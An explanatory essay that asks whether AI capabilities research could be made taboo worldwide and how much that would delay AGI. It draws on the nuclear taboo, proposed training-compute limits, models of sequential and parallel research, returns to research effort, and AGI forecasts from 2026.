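# Could AI capabilities research be made taboo worldwide, and would that delay AGI?

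## What would it mean to make AI capabilities research taboo?

AI capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as inventing better training methods or building larger models. AI safety research is work meant to control those systems, find out what they are doing, or prevent their misuse. Some people who fear advanced AI want capabilities research to become as disreputable as human cloning, so that very few scientists would do it even in a country that allowed it. They hope to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They also fear the superintelligence that could follow, which is AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all of that work. People in the field call the expected time until someone builds AGI a "timeline", so those who want a taboo are trying to lengthen timelines.

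Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the fear of advanced AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, and nobody can set the system's goals by hand afterwards. A system much more capable than people, with goals that nobody chose, might take control away from humanity for good or wipe it out. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%.

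Suppose the campaign for a taboo has worked, and a doctoral student thinks of a way to make language models learn faster. Perhaps no law forbids her to try it, but her supervisor asks her not to raise it again, no journal will send her paper out for review, and an investor who hears the pitch ends the meeting early. Her friends react roughly as if she had said she was cloning a baby. People still use the chatbots they already have, hospitals still run software that reads scans, and safety researchers still probe existing models for faults. But capabilities research no longer offers a career with salaries, prizes and admiration, and most of the people who would have pursued one do other work.

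### What makes a norm a taboo

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, which they uphold through approval and disapproval. A taboo is a strong norm that makes an act close to unthinkable and brings disgrace on whoever does it. A moratorium is a stop that parties agree to or a government orders, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Unlike a taboo, a moratorium has a text, a start and usually some way of ending. Because a taboo has no set way of ending, it is awkward for anyone who wants to delay AGI but not prevent it forever.

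The most useful account of a modern taboo is the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's study of nuclear weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) distinguishes the taboo, which is the belief that using the bomb would be wrong, from the long record of nobody using it. By the same reasoning, a slump in AI research caused by a lack of money would not be a taboo, even if research nearly stopped.

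She lists several features that make the nuclear case more than an ordinary norm. It involves a prohibition against something dangerous, and people expect awful or uncertain consequences, or sanctions, if anyone breaks it. The prohibition also has a "bright line", because a state either uses a nuclear weapon or does not, and the first use would change the world for everyone.

A taboo on research would need a prohibition, though not necessarily a legal one. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons, yet the taboo still constrained governments. People inside and outside the field would also have to see the research as dangerous, because much of the disapproval would come from funders, voters, students and relatives. Awful consequences are harder to link to research. A nuclear explosion kills people the same day, whereas the harm critics expect from papers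 on training methods would come years later, from thousands of them combined. Sanctions such as lost jobs, rejected papers and a bad name would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

A bright line seems the hardest feature of a taboo to establish for AI capabilities research, because research comes in degrees, while a nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't. Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo is mildly encouraging. She argues that people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it against smaller bombs that threatened to blur it. She also finds that taboos exist partly because people believe they do. American leaders were already talking of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of restraint.

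The nuclear taboo covers less than the one that AI's critics want. It forbids first use, but the nuclear states still own bombs, improve them and prepare to fire them. A similar taboo on how AI is used is conceivable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which society does not let an AGI system act on a person who has not consented in advance. Laboratories could obey that rule and still build more capable systems every month. A taboo on capabilities research would have to apply much earlier, while people are still learning how to build such systems.

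### Four possible targets

"Capabilities research" can cover anything from a company's stated ambition to a student's homework. People could come to condemn any of at least four things, some of which would be easier to detect than others.

The narrowest taboo would attach disgrace to the declared goal of building AGI or superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, targets a goal in this way. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A goal is easy to explain to the public, but it is also easy to rename. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which everyone uses the term and assumes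 that others mean the same by it, while opinions on what counts as AGI differ vastly. A company could avoid the taboo by calling its product a general scientific assistant and continuing the same work.

Frontier training runs are a clearer target because the limit can be a number. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and frontier runs are the largest. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below the roughly 4 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They think inspectors could enforce this, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

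But Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and at 10^22 it would no longer need permission. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

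That is why they add research into better algorithms, the target that matters most for a taboo. Inspectors would struggle to police it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an analysis of the innovations that went into two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At the treaty draft's prices, eight H100s cost around $250,000 in 2025. That is more hardware than a household owns but, in Scher's view, little enough to be effectively undetectable. Colleagues generally know what each other are working on, though, so their disapproval might deter research that inspectors can't detect. Algorithm research also depends partly on large runs. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher notes that several of the most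 consequential innovations give a different benefit at large scale. Researchers eventually have to test such ideas on a lot of chips, so condemning large runs would also hamper some of the research into algorithms.

The last possible target is all AI research. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay from 2023, comes close to this, predicting that AI research as such could become morally taboo, socially stigmatised and religiously condemned, and that this would delay the work far more than regulation would. Public disgust may well take this form, because few people who are angry at an industry distinguish between its research methods. Such a taboo would affect far more people than a narrower one. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the leading conferences at about 70,000, while people with at least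 basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. Most of them do not work on anything close to AGI, and some are safety researchers.

### A paper that makes training cheaper

Suppose three people at a university run experiments on eight chips and find a way to train a language model to the same standard with a third of the computing power. They want poorer universities to be able to afford their own models, and they have never thought much about AGI.

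The scope of a taboo determines whether it covers researchers who publish a better algorithm but aren't trying to build AGI and have done only small training runs. A taboo on declared attempts to build AGI, or on frontier training runs, would not cover them. A taboo on research into better algorithms would. Their algorithm gives every lab, including those trying to build AGI, about a year's worth of the usual efficiency gains. A taboo on all AI research would also cover them, along with a radiologist training software to spot tumours.

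This case is hard to settle even under a written treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict work that could "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop dangerous general-purpose systems, and it leaves an international body to interpret the categories and revise them as conditions change. That body would have to decide whether a threefold saving is dramatic. Under a taboo, researchers would have no such body to ask. Safety researchers would also want the paper, because it would let them train three times as many test models for the same money.

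The choice of target could therefore affect whether a taboo delays AGI. If progress owes much to papers like this one, AGI would keep getting closer even if the world shunned every giant training run and every company that announced a plan for AGI. A taboo that covered this paper would require people to condemn three well-meaning academics who have hurt nobody, and it is not obvious that people can be taught to feel that way.

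### Where the idea comes from

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for giving up this kind of knowledge in an essay for *Wired* (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. The only realistic answer he could see was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He wanted verification like that of an arms treaty, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He also wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, a difficulty the cheaper-training paper raises too.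 Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that he preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Joy relied on treaties and conscience, and shame became prominent later. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone had spent years trying to design a safe version and had barely considered slowing the dangerous one. One measure she listed was to "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions". She argued that broad condemnation of AI progress would influence job choices, company policies and national laws.

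Grace did not think this required a world government, and she gave examples of people coordinating without one. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it is bad for them, and avoids wearing Victorian dress in the street, even if they find it beautiful, because it is not done. Norms about acceptable speech can spread because people punish offenders and then punish those who fail to join in, so a fairly small core of believers may be enough to sustain the norm. If researchers knew that AGI was likely to kill them, they would avoid building it for the same reason people avoid eating sand, and no taboo would be needed. But researchers disagree about the danger, so the other examples matter. They are why Grace thought moderately widespread concern could shrink the field by much more than the number of people who were themselves concerned. She was tentative about this, and her first-pass answer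 to whether anyone should try to slow AI was "probably".

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AGI, has called for "an international ban (and taboo) on ASI", or artificial superintelligence. In 2023 he argued that a limit on computing power would not hold by itself, because people would pool many small accounts, crowdfund a large training run, or wait for the price to fall. He thought people bend rules this way when an activity is merely regulated, and that human cloning has no comparable underground because it is seen as disgraceful. With a taboo in place, he argued, governments would only have to pursue isolated rogues, rather than some of the richest companies in the world.

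Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher concerned with the same risk, asked what a government could do by law if it wanted to stop research aimed at machines more capable in general than humanity. He deliberately did not require that the ban be fully enforceable. He argued that a ban people could evade would still slow the work, because researchers generally want to publish their ideas and do something their society considers good or at least neutral. Without publication or social approval, they would lose much of their motive. The vagueness of "trying to build AGI" troubled him less than it troubles most people, because courts already consider states of mind when they convict. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed.

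One reply to Benson-Tilsen pointed out that making research with the stated aim of AGI illegal in the United States is very different from bringing about a world in which nobody anywhere, including intelligence agencies, does research that could lead to AGI. Any version of the idea has to address this difference. Benson-Tilsen's argument about motives is plausible for a young academic, but it applies much less to a state laboratory that never publishes and whose employees believe they are serving their country.

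If governments made frontier AI research a crime, with prison a real possibility, Scher expects that it would also acquire a serious stigma and that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. Disapproval without the threat of prison would presumably reduce effort less. Even if effort fell by 95%, we would not know how much later AGI would arrive, because some work goes no faster with a hundred people than with five. Whether a taboo could delay AGI by years depends on how many researchers, and how much of the work that machines now do for them, would have to stop, and on whether disapproval could stop that many in rival companies and countries at once.

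## How much of the work left before AGI has to be done in sequence?

How far a taboo could delay AGI depends on how much of the remaining work can be divided among researchers and how much has to be done in sequence. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for better training methods. Ten teams can try them all in the time one team would need to try one. But if the eleventh idea depends on the result of a three-month training run, the laboratory has to wait three months however many people it employs. A taboo that halved the number of AI researchers would slow the trials but not lengthen the wait.

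### A model from safety research

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrated the difference between parallel and sequential work with a toy model of safety research. In the model, learning to make AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Four people could do these at the same time, but adding more people would not make any of them faster. The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years, even though nine tenths of the labour could be finished in five.

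Soares used the model to answer researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances safety even more. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the 25-year pieces. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time for them, even if it also completes all 900 years of divisible work. He thought many people could share the work of observing how existing AI models behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds would take a few people a long time. His examples of such slow work were general relativity and fields such as analysis and quantum physics, in which he thought a generation had to grow up with half-right concepts before someone could see past them.

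The same arithmetic applies to capabilities research, though the proportions of sequential and divisible work may be very different. One reader guessed that Soares saw little or no sequential work left in building AGI without making it safe, which would mean he thought roughly the present methods were enough. Another objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. Engineering is much easier to divide among many people, which is how countries speed up technology in wartime. A field may therefore shift from sequential to divisible work once somebody has figured out how to approach its problem, and people disagree about whether AI has reached that point.

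### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

The economist Phil Trammell examines why research can't be divided perfectly in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double output by doing the same thing twice, but researchers can't, because a second copy of the same paper is worth nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

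His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers will double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement, and probably do so several times.

Adding chips would not let AI researchers escape this limit by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell shows why by counting the possible settings of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so wide that light travelling since the Big Bang would have crossed only a tiny part of it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose well only by learning from earlier results.

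He names two bottlenecks. The first is that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers would be useful only if they could avoid duplicating each other's plans and learn from each other's results. A project can use only a limited number of them at any given moment.

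If AI companies already have more researchers than they can use at once, a taboo could drive some of them away without slowing progress. Trammell thinks technology has usually been limited more by a shortage of researchers and equipment than by the need to do work in sequence, and a taboo would slow progress more in that case. He thinks this may change if AI makes researchers extremely plentiful.

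Better tools also raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory would let the engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. Anthropic's "agent teams" coordinate many AI systems on one project, so the project can use more computing power at a time. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies share their biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

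The amount of sequential work left can therefore change. Some work that must be done in order this year may be possible to do in parallel in two years, and a taboo that stopped people from improving the tools would keep more of it sequential.

Trammell does not claim these limits will delay anything. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limits never take effect. If the tools improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself, progress keeps accelerating, but less sharply. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without causing runaway acceleration. He says researchers have barely studied which case applies. One experiment he suggests is giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents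 to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work. Until someone has done that, any estimate of the sequential work left before AGI is a guess.

### Turning the distinction into a delay

Let S be the years of remaining work that must be done in sequence, however many people take part, and let P be the years that the divisible work would take at today's pace. If nothing changes, AGI is S + P years away.

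Now suppose a taboo leaves a fraction f of today's research effort, counting both people and AI systems. The divisible work is a fixed amount of labour, so half the labour needs twice the time, and a fraction f needs P/f years. The sequential steps still take S years. So:

**time left = S + P/f**

Suppose AGI is six years away and a taboo halves the effort. If all the work is divisible, S is 0 and P is 6, so the time left becomes 6/0.5, or 12 years. If four of the six years are sequential, S is 4 and P is 2, so the time left becomes 4 + 2/0.5, or 8 years. The same number of people give up their careers in both cases, but the delay is six years in the first and two in the second. A weaker taboo that stops only a tenth of the effort delays AGI by eight months if all the work is divisible, and by less than three months if four years are sequential.

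The formula assumes that halving the effort halves the speed of divisible work, but the last people to join a field usually add less than the first. It also adds the time for divisible work to the time for sequential steps, as if they couldn't overlap. If researchers could do the two years of divisible work during the four years of sequential steps, AGI would be four years away, not six. A taboo that halved the effort would then stretch the divisible work from two years to four, but it wouldn't delay AGI.

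A taboo could still stop the sequential steps if everyone left the field, and it might delay a step if it drove away the few exceptional people who could take it. S also grows if each step requires a very large training run and nobody will lend the chips. The formula fits a taboo that many people obey but some capable, well-equipped groups ignore, which is probably the more realistic kind.

A large S makes an existing taboo less effective, because abstention slows only the divisible work. But it also gives campaigners more time to establish a new one. Suppose a taboo takes ten years to establish. If AGI is six years away, the taboo comes too late, whatever the mix of work. But if researchers face twelve years of sequential steps and then two years of divisible work, the taboo takes hold while all the divisible work is still ahead. If the two divisible years came first, researchers would finish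 that work long before the taboo took hold.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Using the formula requires an estimate of how much work is left, and the clearest evidence of recent progress comes from tasks that a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel of experts had just forecast a record of 3.4 hours (the median answer) for the end of the year, a level the model nearly reached more than seven months early.

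METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, largely because AI now helps with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times.

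METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next twelve months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data. That would suggest a small S, at least for the next year's gains. But METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the review. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. People still direct Anthropic's research and use the models mostly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

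AI has also gone beyond routine coding. It disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, by linking two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related. P-Zero Research rated Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, though the evaluation was still preliminary when the AI Futures Project described it in August. This evaluation, too, used tasks with checkable answers.

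Performance elsewhere is harder to judge. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on AI governance, said in July that he still expected at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation with a leading model, along with others that only a specialist would notice. He attributes much of the recent improvement to training in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and a computer marks each attempt. That works for code and mathematics, but to learn to run a café this way, an AI system would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. METR similarly worried that its own result might exaggerate how much the models have improved, because the tests behind it use tasks that are easy to verify.

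### Forecasts of the time left

Forecasters looking at this evidence disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is the most alarmed of the well-known groups. Its members have revised their forecasts repeatedly this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that AI companies would have systems better at AI research than any human team before 2029.

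After METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such systems would probably arrive in 2027. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's findings implied had been below 4%.

They published quickly and warned of possible errors. One of their methods extends a trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them, but METR had treated similar self-reports from Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence. The other methods don't rely on self-reports in the same way, but most extend a short recent trend. The main reason for the change was one report on one company.

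The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, was much calmer when it answered in April and May, before METR reviewed Anthropic. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. Together, those answers imply very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 2047 as their median year. AI Impacts has surveyed a broader group, researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest results, from 1,580 respondents.

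| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
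| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The dates would differ less if everyone were forecasting the same event, but probably only slightly less. In the AI Impacts survey, the even-odds date for machines being able to take over every task was 2042. For every occupation it was 2098, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. Few of the respondents work at the leading companies, and their answers were well over a year old when they were published in September. The date for every task was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so 2042 is not a settled expert view and will probably change again. Ord's 80% interval runs from about three years to more than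 a hundred, which is wide enough to include nearly everyone's forecast.

The AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts suit the formula because they estimate S + P before any taboo. If a forecaster already expects public anger to slow the field, their date includes some of the taboo's effect, and adding the formula's delay to that date counts that part twice.

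### Whether present methods are enough

These dates reflect a disagreement about whether researchers can reach AGI by improving what they already have or are still missing something basic. In early 2025, more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered AGI unlikely to come from "scaling up current approaches" (Fortune, 2025). The association's panel of 24 researchers thought the missing abilities included learning continuously, planning far ahead and remembering particular past events, according to the news site The Decoder.

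A system that completes three-hour software tasks has at least some ability to plan, so part of that list now looks less convincing. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought present methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough. The fall from three quarters to half doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the questions and the respondents were different, and 103 is a small sample. "Present methods" also covers more than making models larger.

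In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already exists. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its training. That is a far lower bar than beating the top tenth of professionals in every office job, so these respondents may see the same technology as everyone else and apply the label sooner. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which brings the total who think it is here or at most five years away to 66%. Some of them also think a breakthrough is necessary, so they don't take that need to mean a long wait. They must make up at least 18% of all respondents, since 52.4% think a breakthrough is necessary.

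If present methods are enough, S is probably small. It consists mainly of training runs and experiments that each depend on the one before, and most of the remaining work is engineering that companies can divide among many people and machines. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project has tried to allow for sequential obstacles that his group's model leaves out. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Six months is a tiny S by Soares's standards. Abstention would then slow nearly all of the remaining work, but there would be little work left and hardly any time to persuade anyone to abstain.

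If something basic is missing, S could be much larger, but that depends on how people find the missing piece. Any one of several thousand researchers might come up with some insights. The search for those can be divided among people, because halving the number of people searching doubles the expected wait. So a researcher who says in a survey that AGI needs a breakthrough may be describing a large P. Other insights belong to S because they come only after people have absorbed an earlier one, which Soares thought was common in mathematics and physics.

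Ord adds a source of delay outside research, which is the time it takes to gain experience. Someone who runs a large company or becomes a partner in a law firm has lived through crises that come perhaps once a decade, and running more copies of an AI system doesn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He thinks a superintelligent system might lag behind senior people by six months to twenty years, depending on the job, though pooled experience and simulations could shorten this. Whether that lag belongs in S depends on how much practical competence the definition of AGI requires.

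The length of the timeline may matter more to a taboo's effect than the split between S and P. Suppose half of the remaining work is sequential and a taboo immediately halves the effort. If AGI is two years away, as the most alarmed forecasters think it may well be, the taboo delays it by one year. If AGI is due in 2050, the expert panel's median, the taboo delays it by 12 years, to 2062. An immediate taboo is a simplifying assumption, and it is much less realistic on the two-year timeline, where people would have to come to despise a respected and well-paid profession within months.

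## How much would losing researchers slow AI progress?

The formula S + P/f probably exaggerates how much a taboo could delay AGI, because it assumes that the speed of progress falls in proportion to research effort. If half the world's AI researchers quit tomorrow, other people would run many of the experiments they had planned, and each researcher who stayed would have twice as many chips.

Economists who study growth allow for this with a model that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. A simple form of it is:

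**speed of progress = (research effort)^λ × (how easy the next ideas are to find)**

The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, speed grows with the square root of effort, so doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Cutting effort then also reduces speed by a smaller proportion. Halving the effort leaves √0.5, or 71%, of the speed, and cutting it by 90% leaves √0.1, or 32%.

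Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. A taboo doesn't change this directly, because the discoveries a departing researcher would have made are still there for whoever carries on. So if effort would otherwise have stayed level, divisible work that would have taken P years takes P/f^λ years.

### Why half the researchers might do more than half the work

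Economists usually put λ below 1 not only because of limits on how many people can work in parallel, but also because researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Rival AI companies keep their methods secret, so several may pay for the same discovery, and a smaller field would duplicate less. Progress in a field also depends heavily on its best people.

Losing researchers would reduce duplicated work no matter who left, which would soften the loss. Differences in talent would soften it further only if the weaker researchers left first. If people left at random, losing half of them would mean losing half the talent. If shame worked best on the most admired researchers, who have the most reputation to lose and can most easily find other work, a taboo that removed a tenth of the field might remove far more than a tenth of its useful effort. The f in the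 formula should therefore measure researchers' contributions rather than their number.

λ is difficult to measure cleanly because research effort would have to change suddenly while everything else stayed the same, and in AI the number of researchers has mostly risen while ideas got harder to find. Published estimates therefore tend to combine the two effects in a single number, r, the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. r equals λ/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

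Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of r from Epoch AI, which compared growth in algorithms' efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The median estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. An r of 1.4 fits equally well with a λ of 0.5 and a β of about 0.36, or a λ of 1 and a β of about 0.71. Losing half the researchers would slow progress by 29% in the first case and 50% in the second, so these estimates aren't enough to determine how much a taboo would slow AI.

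The recent speed-up at Anthropic gives a cruder check. METR estimates it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If twelve times the effort produced 1.9 times the speed, λ would be only about 0.26. But METR gives such self-reports little weight, and these concern the newest model, while the 1.9 estimate covers a whole year.

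Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which had risen eightfold from its 2021–2024 level. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. If the true figure were just above two, λ would be about 0.9.

The range from 0.26 to 0.9 is too wide to tell us much, and 0.5 is a convenient middle value. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same square root for chips, so that halving the compute given to research leaves 71% of its pace, but that is also an assumption in a scenario.

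### Progress that comes from more chips

AI also improves because companies train models with more compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, according to Forethought, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code while GPT-2 mostly babbled. Let c be the share of progress that comes from more compute and would continue without new ideas. Then:

**speed = c + (1 − c) × f^λ**

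The table shows the speed that would remain, as a percentage of today's.

| Effort that continues (f) | λ = 1, no gain from compute | λ = 0.5, no gain from compute | λ = 0.5, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 52% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 37% |

Suppose AGI is six years away and all the work is divisible. If λ is 1 and there is no gain from compute, a taboo that halves the effort delays AGI by six years. If λ is 0.5, the delay is about two and a half years, and if c is also 0.3, it is about a year and a half. Scher speculatively estimates that a criminal ban would leave between 1% and 10% of the effort. With λ at 0.5 and c at 0.3, progress would still continue at more than a third of its speed without the ban.

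The compute term is the weakest part of the formula. It implies that AI would keep improving at 30% of today's speed forever, even with no researchers left. A company could train a larger copy of last year's model, and perhaps another the year after, but each increase in size brings engineering problems that somebody has to solve, and the gains might stop. The formula also adds the effects of compute and ideas, when they partly multiply each other. A new training method can give a company a profitable use for chips that would otherwise have been of little use to it, and researchers need chips to test their methods.

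### How large is the compute share?

One way to estimate c is to measure the gains from chips and ideas on the same scale. For a survey of forecasters, METR did this with "effective compute", meaning how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If a company doubles its compute and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. Because the two gains multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

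Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary. Scher and his colleagues used threefold in their treaty draft. Forethought chose fourfold, a compromise between an estimate for training models and a higher one for running them. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

If training compute doubles every year, c is 0.28 if algorithms improve sixfold a year and 0.39 if they improve threefold. If compute quadruples every year, c is 0.44 or 0.56, respectively. So c is 0.3 only if compute grows fairly slowly or algorithms improve fast.

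Anthropic's recent disclosures fit a low value. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found.

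Anthropic may be unusual, though. McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two statements are compatible because a model's training total doesn't include the compute researchers use for experiments, many of which fail. Those experiments can use a great deal of compute even when the final training run is small.

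Kaplan also published figures that allow a rough comparison of the gains from improving a base model and from improving the training that follows. Companies first train the base model to predict text, then train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5, a larger model that predicted text better than any of them, scored 137. Compared with GPT-4o, the better base model added ten points, and better later training added up to 22.

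The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph in a similar way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Toby Ord worries that this lack of improvement is partly an artefact of measurement, and base models have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

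The arrival of reasoning models shows how much one idea can matter, although the later training can't all be counted as "ideas" because it also uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to this kind of training. A taboo that had kept a few people from developing the method might have slowed the field more than the loss of thousands of other researchers.

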